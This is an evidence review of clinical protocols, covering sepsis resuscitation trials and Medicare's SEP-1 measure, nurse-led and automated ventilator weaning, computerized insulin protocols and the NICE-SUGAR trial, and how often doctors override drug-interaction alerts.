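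Rivers, Nguyen and colleagues (2001), in *Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock*, randomly assigned 263 patients to the protocol or to standard treatment. In the protocol group, 30.5% died in hospital, compared with 46.5% of the standard-treatment group. That is one fewer death for about every six patients treated with the protocol, a very large effect for a change in how doctors use ordinary drugs and fluids.

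NEJM Clinician later called the protocol "clearly superior" to treatment by physicians' judgement, but the trial did not compare it with judgement alone. Doctors treating the comparison group also had a protocol, with the same targets for vein pressure and minimum blood pressure, and a target for urine output. They had more discretion over how to reach these targets, and they did not monitor the oxygen in blood returning to the heart. The protocol group also received about 1.5 litres more fluid in the first six hours. Washington University Emergency Medicine points out that nobody can tell which part of the package saved lives. The emergency staff knew which group each patient was in and may have looked after the protocol group more attentively, although the intensive care doctors who took over did not know.

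According to the commentary *Management of septic shock*, US and European intensive care societies nevertheless recommended the protocol in their 2004 guidelines and kept it in the 2008 and 2012 updates, mainly because of this one trial. Many hospitals never adopted it in full because they doubted that a result from one hospital would hold elsewhere and worried about the protocol's complexity, risks and cost.

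### ProCESS, ARISE and ProMISe

Three much larger trials tested the protocol again and published their results in 2014 and 2015.

| Trial | Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with the Rivers protocol | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS | 31 in the US | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| ARISE | 51, mostly in Australia and New Zealand | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| ProMISe | 56 in England | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% |

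(ProCESS counted deaths in hospital within 60 days, and the other two counted all deaths within 90 days.)

In usual care, doctors decided for themselves what to monitor and which treatments to give. ProCESS also had a third group, whose doctors followed a simpler protocol. They used ordinary bedside measurements to keep blood pressure and fluid within set ranges, and did not have to insert a catheter (NIH, *Sepsis study comparing three treatment methods shows same survival rate*, 2014). In that group 18.2% died, too close to the 18.9% in usual care to count as an improvement. Since this gentler protocol did not clearly help either, the invasiveness of the Rivers protocol was not the only problem.

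Rowan, Angus and colleagues (2017), in *Early, Goal-Directed Therapy for Septic Shock*, pooled the three trials, leaving out the simpler protocol. Among the 3,723 patients, 24.9% of those on the Rivers protocol died, compared with 25.4% of those given usual care. These results are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm, but not with an effect close to the size of the one in Detroit. The protocol did not help even the patients with the most severe shock. Patients on the protocol also spent slightly longer in intensive care, and their treatment cost more.

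*Trial of early, goal-directed resuscitation for septic shock* (Mouncey, Osborn and colleagues, 2015) reports that adherence in the ProMISe trial was 86% to 95%, so poor adherence does not explain the result. Staff gave dobutamine to 18% of the protocol group and 4% of the usual-care group, and transfused more than twice as many protocol patients as usual-care patients. At six hours, the protocol patients had slightly worse organ-failure scores, though these partly reflect how much treatment a patient is receiving.

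### Whether the protocol was ever needed

One explanation is that the protocol never worked, and that the Detroit result came from chance or from unusual patients. The review *Surviving sepsis* points out that the blood returning to the heart in Detroit was on average only 49% saturated with oxygen, while most other studies of sepsis report about 70%. The Detroit patients may have come to hospital later, and more of them had other illnesses. In ProMISe the first reading averaged 70%, which means that a typical patient already met the protocol's most distinctive target when monitoring began. (The comparison is imperfect, because the ProMISe patients had already received fluid by then.)

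Rivers and his colleagues argue instead that hospitals had already learned from the Detroit trial to treat sepsis early. In *Early goal-directed therapy in severe sepsis and septic shock*, a reply from Rivers's group, Nguyen, Jaehne and colleagues (2016) note that Henry Ford had no sepsis protocol when their trial began, while the hospitals in the later trials did. Doctors in the later trials had also usually given antibiotics and fluid before a patient entered the study. Counting from arrival at hospital, the protocol group got about 1.5 litres more fluid than the comparison group in Detroit, but only about 0.2 litres more in ARISE and ProMISe. If early fluid saved lives in Detroit, the later trials barely tested its effect.

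Rowan and colleagues have evidence against the idea that usual care did well only because it had absorbed the protocol. If that were true, the protocol should have helped more at hospitals whose usual care involved less fluid or fewer vasopressors, but they found no benefit there either. Even those hospitals, though, had spotted the patients early, and a research team that identifies a patient as being in septic shock has already done a large part of the doctor's job. The NIH cautions that ProCESS cannot show what happens where staff are slow to recognise the condition.

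Deaths from sepsis fell between the Rivers trial in Detroit and the later trials. Nguyen and colleagues cite figures from Australia and New Zealand, where the death rate from septic shock dropped from 40% in 2000 to 22% in 2012. JournalFeed's *How Early Goal-Directed Therapy Changed Sepsis Care* describes the Rivers trial as a "wake up call" that may have made this possible. That may well be right, but intensive care improved in many other ways over those years, and hospitals may also have begun to diagnose milder cases. The English hospitals in ProMISe may have learned from the Rivers trial, but they had not routinely used its full protocol. Most plausibly, treating patients early mattered, and the oxygen target and its transfusions added little for patients whom doctors were already treating early.

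How much a protocol helps depends on how good care is without it. Suppose prompt treatment cuts a patient's risk of death from 40% to 30%, and a protocol guarantees prompt treatment. At a hospital that treats 60% of its patients late, the protocol saves 6 lives per 100 patients. At one that treats only 5% late, it saves 1 life per 200. If the protocol's extra catheters, transfusions and fluid also kill 1 patient in 100, it still saves a net 5 lives per 100 patients at the first hospital, but causes a net 1 extra death per 200 at the second.

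A protocol does not always help more where usual care is worse, though, because it also depends on equipment and staff that its designers assumed would be available. Andrews and colleagues (2017) tested a protocol of early fluid, vasopressors and transfusion on about 200 adults with sepsis and low blood pressure at a hospital in Zambia, most of whom had HIV. About 48% of the protocol group died, against 33% with usual care. The hospital had little capacity to ventilate patients, so extra fluid in the lungs was more dangerous there than in Detroit.

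### New York's regulations and Medicare's SEP-1

In 2012 a 12-year-old New York boy, Rory Staunton, died of sepsis after an emergency department had sent him home. The next year New York became the first US state to require every hospital to have protocols for recognising and treating sepsis, train its staff in them and report its results to the state. Hospitals could write their own protocols, but these had to include prompt blood cultures, antibiotics and a test for lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. For patients in shock, the protocols also had to include fluid and, if that was not enough, vasopressors.

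Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began a national measure called SEP-1 in 2015. Hospitals review a sample of their sepsis cases, up to 20 a month, and report the share in which staff completed every required step. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) lists the steps, which are timed from when the record shows a suspected infection, at least two signs of inflammation and a failing organ.

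- Within three hours, staff must measure lactate, take blood cultures and give antibiotics. Patients with low blood pressure or a lactate of 4 or more must also get 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight.
- Within six hours, staff must repeat the lactate test if the first result was above 2. Patients in septic shock must get vasopressors if their blood pressure stays low, and a clinician must record a fresh check of their circulation.

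SEP-1 puts pressure on hospitals, which pass it on to clinicians through standard orders, reviews of failed cases and software that detects sepsis. It does not require Rivers's targets for venous pressure or oxygen, and it does not stop a doctor from giving less fluid to a particular patient.

A case passes only if staff complete every step. If a case requires six steps and a hospital completes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, 53% of its cases will pass. Average compliance across US hospitals is about 49%, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. A doctor who gives antibiotics within 20 minutes but repeats the lactate test ten minutes late gets the same score as one who does nothing. Among the 255 failed cases that Rhee and colleagues examined, 50 failed first on the repeat lactate test and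 42 on late antibiotics.

### The fixed volume of fluid

The most common reason for failing, in 79 of the 255 cases, was not giving the full volume of fluid in time. For a patient who weighs 80 kilograms, the full volume is 2.4 litres in three hours. A weak heart may not be able to pump that much extra fluid, which then backs up into the lungs, and failing kidneys cannot get rid of it. A doctor might use judgement and give such a patient half a litre, then listen to the lungs before giving more, but a fixed volume rules this out.

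None of the four trials compared 30 ml per kilogram with a smaller volume. ProMISe excluded patients who already had acute fluid on the lungs, so it provides little evidence about those most at risk from extra fluid. Seymour and colleagues (2017) studied 49,331 patients treated in New York hospitals under the state's regulations. Each hour's delay in giving antibiotics was associated with about 4% higher odds of death, but the time taken to finish the fluid made no clear difference. These findings support a deadline for antibiotics more than one for a fixed volume of fluid.

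The evidence that the full volume harms people with heart or kidney failure is also weaker than the physiology would suggest. Kuttab and colleagues (2019) found that patients at one US hospital who did not get it within three hours were more likely to die, whether or not they had these conditions. But doctors may have given less fluid to the patients who looked frailest, which would produce the same pattern even if the fluid had no effect. So a doctor who gives less to someone with heart failure has a good reason, but no trial supports either that decision or a hospital's insistence on the full amount.

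SEP-1 at first made no exception for heart or kidney failure. Medicare later changed the specification to let a case pass with a smaller volume of fluid if the clinician records the amount and a reason for it, such as heart failure, kidney failure or a blood pressure that has already recovered. For patients with obesity, clinicians may also base the volume on ideal rather than actual body weight. These changes turned a fixed dose into a default that clinicians can override by recording a reason, though a case still fails if the doctor makes the right decision but forgets to document it.

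A note that a patient may have septic shock is enough to trigger the extra steps for shock, even if the patient's measurements do not show it. A doctor who wants to protect the hospital's score therefore has a reason not to record a suspicion that colleagues on the next shift would want to know about.

### Whether the mandates lowered deaths

The best evidence for a mandate comes from New York. Kahn and colleagues (2019) compared about a million sepsis admissions there and in four states without such regulations. Mortality fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states. After adjusting for differences between patients and for earlier trends, they estimated that by the end of the study, mortality in New York was about 3 percentage points lower than it would have been without the mandate.

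New York had more room to improve, which fits the idea that a mandate helps most where care is worst. But the regulations combined protocols with training, public attention and compulsory reporting, and the study cannot separate their effects. Hospitals might have improved just as much if the state had made them report deaths but let them decide how to treat patients.

SEP-1 has a weaker record. In a 2021 study of 114 hospitals, Rhee's group found that doctors tested lactate more often after the measure began, but that deaths did not fall faster than before.

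Defenders of SEP-1 often point out that patients whose care complies with it are less likely to die. Rhee and colleagues tested this in 2025 by reading the records of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals in detail. Of those whose care complied, 11.9% died, compared with 16.1% of the rest. But the patients whose care failed had often been harder to diagnose and treat. More of them were confused, had no fever or needed an urgent procedure such as a breathing tube. The apparent benefit shrank as the researchers took more of these differences into account:

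| What the comparison allows for | Odds of death with compliant care, relative to non-compliant care |
|---|---|
| Hospital only | 0.60 |
| Also age and other long-term illnesses | 0.71 |
| Also source of infection | 0.71 |
| Also severity of illness | 0.86 |
| Also complications in diagnosis and treatment | 1.08 |

A figure of 1 would mean no difference. The last estimate is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from 39% lower odds to 91% higher. The study therefore undermines the usual evidence that complying with SEP-1 saves lives, but does not show that compliance has no benefit. Most patients in the non-compliant group still received much of the required treatment, so the comparison cannot show what would happen to patients who got none of it.

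### Objections, replies and the measure in 2026

Infectious-disease specialists object most strongly to the deadline for antibiotics. They accept that speed matters in septic shock, but think the evidence is weaker for sepsis without shock, where a doctor often has time to find out whether the patient has a bacterial infection. The diagnosis is often unclear. In hindsight, about a quarter of Rhee and colleagues' 590 patients had come to hospital mainly because of something other than a bacterial infection, such as heart failure or cancer. A rule that rewards giving antibiotics within three hours will lead doctors to give them to many people who do not need them, which exposes those patients to side effects and encourages resistant bacteria.

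In 2023, societies for infectious-disease and emergency doctors jointly opposed tying SEP-1 to payment. The journalist Dorothy Brooks reported that their coalition wanted a measure that uses data from electronic records and matches the federal definition for tracking sepsis. The American Hospital Association called SEP-1 "well-intentioned but flawed" and warned of unintended consequences.

Patient groups reply that without such a measure hospitals would go back to treating sepsis late and inconsistently. Sepsis Alliance (2025) calls SEP-1 the only national measure of whether patients get timely treatment, and argues that the earliest hours affect what happens later. This argument is serious, because how doctors acted in ProCESS and ProMISe is a poor guide to what happens in a small hospital at night when nobody has thought of sepsis. But it supports deadlines for recognition and antibiotics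 in obvious shock more strongly than it supports giving everyone with low blood pressure the same volume of fluid per kilogram.

Medicare has kept the measure and now counts SEP-1 towards hospital payments. Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023) reported the plan to do so from fiscal year 2026. For October 2026 to September 2027, hospitals start earning achievement points at 61.8% compliance, and the benchmark for top performance is 86.1%, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024). SEP-1 is one of six safety measures that together make up a quarter of a hospital's score, so it accounts for roughly 4% of the total. The money at stake is small, but hospitals' results are also public.

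In January, CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, still listed SEP-1 among the measures that hospitals must report for fiscal year 2028. In July, the agency's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) made no changes to SEP-1 but added a measure of how many sepsis patients return to hospital within 30 days, which will affect payments from fiscal year 2030.

END SEPSIS (2025), a campaign group founded by Rory Staunton's parents, also wants Medicare to measure deaths from sepsis. This would let doctors choose how much fluid to give while holding the hospital responsible for the result. The measure would need to adjust for how ill patients were when they arrived, but Rhee and colleagues could find many of the differences that mattered only by reading individual records.

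## Letting nurses, therapists and computers run ventilators and insulin by protocol

Sepsis protocols are mostly instructions for doctors, but protocols for taking patients off ventilators let nurses and, especially in North America, respiratory therapists take steps that would otherwise wait for a doctor. Respiratory therapists specialise in running breathing equipment. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs through a tube in the windpipe. The longer a patient is on one, the higher the risk of a lung infection, or of blood clots from lying still. But if staff take the tube out too early, the patient may tire and need it put back.

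Weaning a patient off a ventilator depends on someone noticing that the patient is ready. Doctors in intensive care see to unstable patients first, so a stable patient who is ready to come off can easily be left on the ventilator until the next day.

### A daily weaning protocol

Krishnan, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *A Prospective, Controlled Trial of a Protocol-based Strategy to Discontinue Mechanical Ventilation*, describe a protocol they tested at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Nurses and therapists screened every ventilated patient once a day. A patient went no further that day if any of these applied:

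- The pressure inside the skull was high, or staff suspected that it was.
- The patient had unstable heart disease or a heart rate above 140.
- Blood oxygen was below 92%.
- The ventilator was supplying more than 50% oxygen, or more than a minimal pressure between breaths.
- The patient was on muscle-paralysing drugs, had no cough or gag reflex, or did not respond to pain.
- A doctor had forbidden the screen.

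Patients who passed then breathed for a minute without the ventilator's help. Staff divided the number of breaths per minute by the average size of a breath in litres, and patients passed if the result was 105 or less. A patient taking 25 breaths of 0.4 litres scores 63 and passes, while one taking 35 breaths of 0.25 litres scores 140 and fails. The test fails patients whose breathing is fast and shallow because this suggests that they will soon tire.

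Patients then breathed largely on their own for an hour, with the tube still in and the ventilator supplying only a slight constant pressure, plus a little extra help if the tube was narrow. Staff ended the trial if the heart rate rose by more than 20 beats, blood oxygen fell below 88%, blood pressure changed sharply, or the patient had chest pain or a disturbed heart rhythm. They also ended it for "marked distress", which the protocol did not define, so the decision depended partly on the nurse's judgement. Patients who failed went back on the ventilator until the next morning.

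Nurses and therapists could do all this without a doctor's order, but they still needed one to remove the tube from a patient who passed. Doctors were on their rounds from about 8 to 11 a.m., and nurses were often reluctant to interrupt them. A doctor who was interrupted tended to put off the decision until the team reached that patient. The last breathing trial before the tube came out was meant to take an hour but typically took three, compared with 1.6 hours when doctors had ordered the trial themselves.

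### The Ely and Kollef trials

The Johns Hopkins protocol was based on one that Ely, Baker and colleagues had tested on 300 patients (*Effect on the duration of mechanical ventilation of identifying patients capable of breathing spontaneously*, 1996). Staff screened all of them daily. In the protocol group, patients who passed had a two-hour breathing trial. If that went well, the researchers told the doctor that the patient had an "85% chance" of staying off the ventilator for 48 hours (quoted in Rubenfeld, *Weaning physicians from weaning*). In the comparison group, doctors did not see the screening results, and patients had a breathing trial only if a doctor ordered one (*A simple breathing test can cut your vent costs*).

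Patients in the protocol group spent a median of 4.5 days on the ventilator, compared with 6 days in the comparison group, although they were sicker at the start. They typically came off the ventilator within one day of first passing the screen, while patients in the comparison group took three days. Complications, which included needing the breathing tube again and staying on the ventilator for more than 21 days, affected 20% of the protocol group and 41% of the comparison group. The protocol did not shorten stays in intensive care.

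The doctors in this trial kept control of every decision, including when to remove the tube, but the protocol changed what happened if they did nothing. A patient whom no doctor thinks about stays on the ventilator under usual care, whereas the protocol gives that patient a breathing trial and has the doctor told if the patient passes. The doctors in the comparison group may have been good at judging readiness once they considered it.

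Kollef, Shapiro and colleagues (1997), in *A randomized, controlled trial of protocol-directed versus physician-directed weaning from mechanical ventilation*, randomly assigned 357 patients in four intensive care units to weaning by nurses and therapists under a protocol or to weaning directed by doctors. The median time on the ventilator was 35 hours with the protocol and 44 hours without it, and death rates were similar. The difference in time was just significant on one standard statistical test and just short of significance on another, so chance could explain it. The protocol patients were also slightly less ill.

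Doctors were told before weaning began and could change the plan. According to Relias Media's *Weaning By Protocol is Safe and Effective*, they did so for 7% of patients, delaying weaning for half of them and speeding it up for the rest. The units used three different weaning methods, and none was clearly faster than the others. Most of the time saved came from starting earlier, after about 40 hours on average instead of 58.

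### Why staffing matters

Krishnan and colleagues found no clear benefit. They assigned 299 patients to the protocol or to usual care by whether their hospital number was odd or even. The median time on the ventilator was 60 hours with the protocol and 68 hours without it, a difference that could easily be chance. About three-quarters of each group came off the ventilator successfully. Staff screened patients on 86% of the days required, so poor adherence is unlikely to explain the lack of a clear benefit.

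The unit had unusually many doctors, with two senior doctors and ten trainees for 14 beds. They filled in a printed template covering each patient's organ systems before a daily round that lasted about three hours. Krishnan and colleagues asked the researchers who ran earlier trials how many hours doctors had spent in the units they studied.

| Trial | Doctor-hours per bed per day | Median time on ventilator with protocol | Median time with usual care |
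|---|---|---|---|
| Ely and colleagues | 3.5 | 4.5 days | 6 days |
| Kollef and colleagues | 4.0 | 35 hours | 44 hours |
| Krishnan and colleagues | 9.5 | 60 hours | 68 hours |

As with the sepsis protocols, the benefit of a daily screen depends on how good care is without it. Suppose a busy doctor has a one in three chance each day of asking whether a patient could breathe without the ventilator. A patient who is ready will wait three days on average for the doctor to ask, and a daily screen removes most of that wait. If doctors already ask every day, there is almost no wait to remove.

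Nurses can also supply this attention. In one of Kollef's four units, which had only a part-time medical director, the protocol patients spent longer on the ventilator, 48 hours against 40. Nurses in that unit had already been doing much of the weaning before the trial. The protocol may have slowed nurses who were managing well without it, though one unit is too few to be sure.

The Johns Hopkins result is also less different from Kollef's than it looks. The protocol group came off about 8 hours sooner at Johns Hopkins and 9 hours sooner in Kollef's trial. Krishnan and colleagues had designed their trial to detect a difference of a whole day, so it could easily have missed a saving of a few hours. (Their estimate shrank to under an hour once they adjusted for differences between the groups.)

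In *Clinical trial of a weaning protocol* (2004), Alan Morris, an intensive care doctor in Utah, raised another problem with the trial. Everyone in the unit had trained in the protocol for two months, and some of the trainees had probably met it at a sister hospital that already used it. Doctors could also use the same breathing tests on the usual-care patients, so care in the two groups may have become similar. Tobin, the editor of the journal that published the trial, had instead concluded that an intelligent doctor who adapts research to each patient should outperform a protocol applied inflexibly. The data do not support this, because the doctors only matched the protocol, and they needed more than twice as many hours per bed as doctors in the earlier trials.

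Cochrane's *The usefulness of weaning protocols*, a 2014 review, pooled 17 trials with 2,434 patients. Protocols reduced time on the ventilator by 26% on average, with a plausible range of 13% to 37%, and did no extra harm. Chance would explain only about a third of the variation between the trials' results. The reviewers could not test whether staffing explained the rest, because too few trials had described it. They found no benefit in neurosurgical units, where many patients can breathe well enough but may not be awake enough to keep their airway clear.

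The order of the steps can matter too. *Ventilation‐Weaning Protocols in Children Admitted to Pediatric Intensive Care Units*, a 2025 review, includes one trial in which daily screening and a breathing test saved 1.2 days and another in which a similar protocol saved no time. In the second, staff had to turn the ventilator down to minimal settings before they could assess whether the child was ready, which used up the time the protocol should have saved.

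Despite the favourable trials, nurse-led weaning is still not widespread, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse-led weaning protocols*.

### Morris's computer protocols

Two nurses at Johns Hopkins could disagree about whether a patient was in marked distress. Morris regards this room for disagreement as a flaw. He argues that most protocols leave clinicians to fill in missing steps, so patients with the same condition get different treatment depending on who is on duty. *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* calls a protocol "explicit" if it is detailed enough that different clinicians, given the same data, would all give the same order. Such protocols soon have so many branches that only a computer can keep track of them.

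A protocol that gives the same order for the same data can still treat patients differently. An insulin protocol that uses a patient's blood sugar and how fast it is falling can give different doses to two patients in neighbouring beds. For the same readings, it will give the same dose at 3 a.m. as at noon, whichever nurse is on duty. Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists they copied because the formulas were consistent in this way.

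Morris also wants consistency for a scientific reason. *The evolution of eProtocols that enable reproducible clinical research and care methods* (Blagev, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2012), which he co-wrote, points out that most treatments have effects too small for any doctor to detect from experience. If doctors also treat patients differently from one another, even a large study may miss these effects. When the team at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City had no evidence for a step, they agreed on a reasonable rule and kept to it so that they could later test a change against it.

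Writing the rules forced clinicians to put their worries into numbers. When the Utah team took their insulin protocol to eight other hospitals, some doctors feared that it would lower blood sugar "too rapidly", so the group had to agree on how fast that was. They also shortened the wait for the next measurement from two hours to one whenever blood sugar was below the target. Some seemingly tacit expertise can evidently become a rule once someone insists on an exact answer, but only if clinicians can name the worry.

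The computer only displayed an insulin instruction, which the nurse or doctor accepted or declined. Anyone who declined picked a reason from a menu or typed one, and the team used these reasons to improve the rules. In *Treatment algorithms and protocolized care*, Morris discusses only tools whose output clinicians always examine and explicitly accept or reject. Blagev and colleagues report that staff at LDS Hospital accepted about 94% of the insulin instructions. Morris, Orme and Truwit give a range of 91% to 98% in *A replicable method for blood glucose control in critically Ill patients*.

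These acceptance rates are remarkably high, given that doctors overrode the kidney-disease alert more than half the time. This may be because the team involved nurses and doctors in writing the rules and fixed the ones that people rejected. Staff may also have accepted instructions without checking them, because accepting was easier than explaining a refusal, and acceptance rates don't show how often that happened.

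The computer was better at keeping blood sugar within the target range. Compared with a simple guideline, it raised the share of readings in that range from 21% to 39% and lowered the average from 142 to 115 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). Compared with a paper protocol, it raised the share from 28% to 42% and lowered the average from 134 to 116 mg/dl.

### NICE-SUGAR and the wrong target

The Utah team had built the protocol after research suggested that controlling high blood sugar saved lives. The main evidence came from a 2001 trial in Leuven, Belgium, where patients, most of them surgical, were less likely to die if staff kept their blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dl. The same centre failed to repeat the result in medical patients in 2006, according to Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR*. By then many professional bodies were recommending tight control. Some doctors rarely used it,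 partly because too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low.

The NICE-SUGAR trial tested the target on 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009, *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*). Staff treated both groups by following a computer algorithm on a website, so the trial compared two glucose targets and did not compare the algorithm with clinical judgement.

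| | Tight control | Conventional control |
|---|---|---|
| Target blood sugar | 81 to 108 mg/dl | 180 mg/dl or less |
| Average achieved | 115 mg/dl | 144 mg/dl |
| Severely low blood sugar at least once | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Died within 90 days | 27.5% | 24.9% |

Tight control caused about one extra death for every 38 patients. The average blood sugar in the tight-control group was almost exactly what the Utah computer protocol had achieved when its designers reported better control than with a guideline or a paper version. Patients in Utah may have fared differently, but hitting the target more often did not show that they were better off. A hospital that replaced a loosely followed guideline with a computer that applied the same advice more consistently could have harmed more patients.

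The Utah team had also reported that severely low blood sugar was rare, at 0.08% of measurements. Finfer and colleagues counted patients instead, and the share of patients affected would be higher than the share of measurements. A patient tested every two hours for four days has 48 measurements. At a rate of 0.08%, about 4% of such patients would have at least one severely low reading, if those readings were spread evenly among them.

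Being able to override the algorithm did little to protect patients. Doctors withdrew 3.8% of patients from tight control and 1.6% from conventional control, so some doctors probably did notice problems. But staff could not see most of the harm. About 275 of every 1,000 patients would die with tight control and 249 without it, and nobody caring for them could tell which 26 deaths were the extra ones. A nurse can catch an order that is wrong for her patient, such as more insulin for someone who has just stopped eating, but she can't see that the blood sugar target is slightly too low for everyone.

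Morris could fairly reply that consistency helped expose the mistake. Finfer and colleagues credit their computer algorithm with making such complex treatment uniform across many hospitals, and a difference of 2.6 percentage points could have gone undetected if every doctor had improvised. But the researchers also needed a comparison, which they had because they randomly assigned half the patients to a different target. A hospital that puts every patient on one protocol has no comparison group, and may never find out that its target is wrong.

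Finfer and colleagues acknowledge that the harm might have come from their particular algorithm, or might apply mainly to patients fed through the gut, as most of theirs were. The trial therefore does not prove that every method of tight control is harmful. The extra deaths were mostly from heart and circulation problems, for reasons the trial did not establish.

### Ventilators that adjust themselves

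Newer ventilators adjust their own settings. One widely studied system, INTELLiVENT-ASV, measures the oxygen in the patient's blood and the carbon dioxide in each breath out, and continually adjusts the oxygen supply, the pressure, and the size and rate of breaths. It reduces its support as the patient breathes more and restores it if the patient gets into difficulty. It can also run the breathing trial.

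*Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials of 11 such systems. Automation reduced the time on the ventilator by 24% and made patients less likely to need the breathing tube put back in, with little or no effect on deaths. But the 62 trials averaged only about 80 patients each, and their results varied even more than those of the earlier weaning trials. Some compared automation with a protocol that staff carried out, and others compared it with care that followed no protocol.

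The largest trial, ACTiVE, came out after that review. Sinnige and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*, analysed 1,201 patients at seven Dutch and Swiss units. They counted how many of the first 28 days each patient was alive and off the ventilator, with zero for anyone who died. There was no real difference between the medians, 16.7 days with automation and 16.3 without it, and death rates were about the same. Fewer patients on automated ventilation had severely low oxygen, 16% against 21%, but the researchers compared many outcomes, so this could be chance.

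NEJM Clinician points out that most earlier trials were small or took place in units where practice varied. In ACTiVE, the comparison group had excellent care. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of the trial by intensive care doctors, staff in both groups followed weaning protocols and checked at least three times a day whether the tube could come out. This left little delay for automation to remove, much as there had been little for the protocol to remove at Johns Hopkins.

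Clinicians in ACTiVE could override the automated settings at any time, and they alone decided when to remove the breathing tube. If patients who were ready to have it removed had to wait for that decision, better ventilator settings could not have shortened the wait. The Bottom Line suggests that automation might help more in hospitals with fewer or less experienced staff, but the trial included no such hospitals.

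## Drug orders that a computer questions or blocks

Staff in Utah accepted more than nine in ten of the computer's insulin instructions, but doctors usually override the warnings that appear when they order drugs.

Suppose a woman of 70 takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat, and comes into hospital with a urine infection. A junior doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. When the doctor signs the order, the software checks the new drug against each drug already on the woman's list, using a table of known interactions. The table includes this pair because patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. A window opens showing the two drugs and the risk, often with a menu of reasons for going ahead. The doctor can cancel the order, or take a second or two to pick "will monitor as recommended" and carry on.

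This alert is interruptive, because the doctor has to respond before continuing. A passive alert appears on the screen but needs no response. Either kind may be based only on the pair of drugs, and not on other facts such as whether the woman has taken both before without trouble.

### Override rates and alert fatigue

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of drug alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The reasons they gave most often were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. The software records both as overrides, even if the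 doctor then follows the advice by ordering the blood test or lowering the dose.

Hospitals often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many irrelevant alerts that they start to ignore the relevant ones too. The concept is vague. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 reviews and found only one with a working definition, which just counted alerts. The paper recommends looking for a lasting fall in the share of alerts that doctors respond to appropriately. By that standard, a doctor who has always dismissed useless alerts and still acts on the good ones is not fatigued.

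Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. The doctors complained of alerts that were irrelevant, kept coming back, or arrived several at once, in one case up to ten. They rarely blamed the total number of alerts. For example, a prompt about a patient's resuscitation plan might appear when the doctor had opened the chart for something else. Many had learned to recognise an alert by its layout and cancel it unread, which one doctor compared to "whack-a-mole". Fatigue was worse on after-hours shifts, when they covered several wards. They also learned from colleagues to click through alerts.

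Some alerts appear at the wrong moment because of how hospitals divide the work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that asks doctors to check which drugs a patient was taking at home. It appears if a doctor mistakenly opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it, so the doctor can do little except close the window.

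Minor warnings can also distract doctors from serious ones. *Provider and pharmacist responses to warfarin drug–drug interaction alerts* covered 137 hospital admissions in which a critical warfarin alert fired. Doctors responded appropriately in about 20% of them and pharmacists in about 10%. The only factor linked to a poor response from doctors was a larger number of less important alerts at the same time.

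### Which overrides were justified

To find out how many overrides were justified, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to check the patients' records against criteria drawn from guidelines. The answer depends heavily on the type of alert. A study by Nanji and colleagues, one of those that Poly and colleagues reviewed, covered several types at outpatient clinics between 2009 and 2011. The last column of the table combines that study's two results, assuming that the overrides judged were typical.

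| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergic to the drug | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Same drug ordered twice | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% | 37 |
| Drug unsuitable at the patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69 |

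Doctors overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts, but they were usually right to do so. Many records list an allergy to a drug that the patient has since taken safely. A hospital that judged its alerts by override rates alone would try to make doctors obey the allergy alerts, but it would do better to correct the allergy lists.

Results differed widely in other studies of the same types of alert. Across the review, the share of interaction overrides that reviewers approved ranged from 0% to 95%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, over the same three years as the outpatient study. Its reviewers approved 68% of 496 overrides, although these came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. The practices had also screened out many unimportant alerts, which should have left fewer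 that a doctor could rightly dismiss.

Within each study, reviewers usually agreed closely, but they were applying the same written criteria. Their agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently, not that the criteria were right. The gap between 12% and 68% suggests that at least one panel was too strict or too lenient, unless the alerts differed greatly between studies.

In the Harvard-linked practices, some of the unjustified overrides exposed patients to sharp falls in blood pressure, damage to the heart, and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal reaction to certain combinations of drugs. Only five of the 23 studies in the review checked whether patients actually came to harm, and all five reported more harm from drugs after inappropriate overrides.

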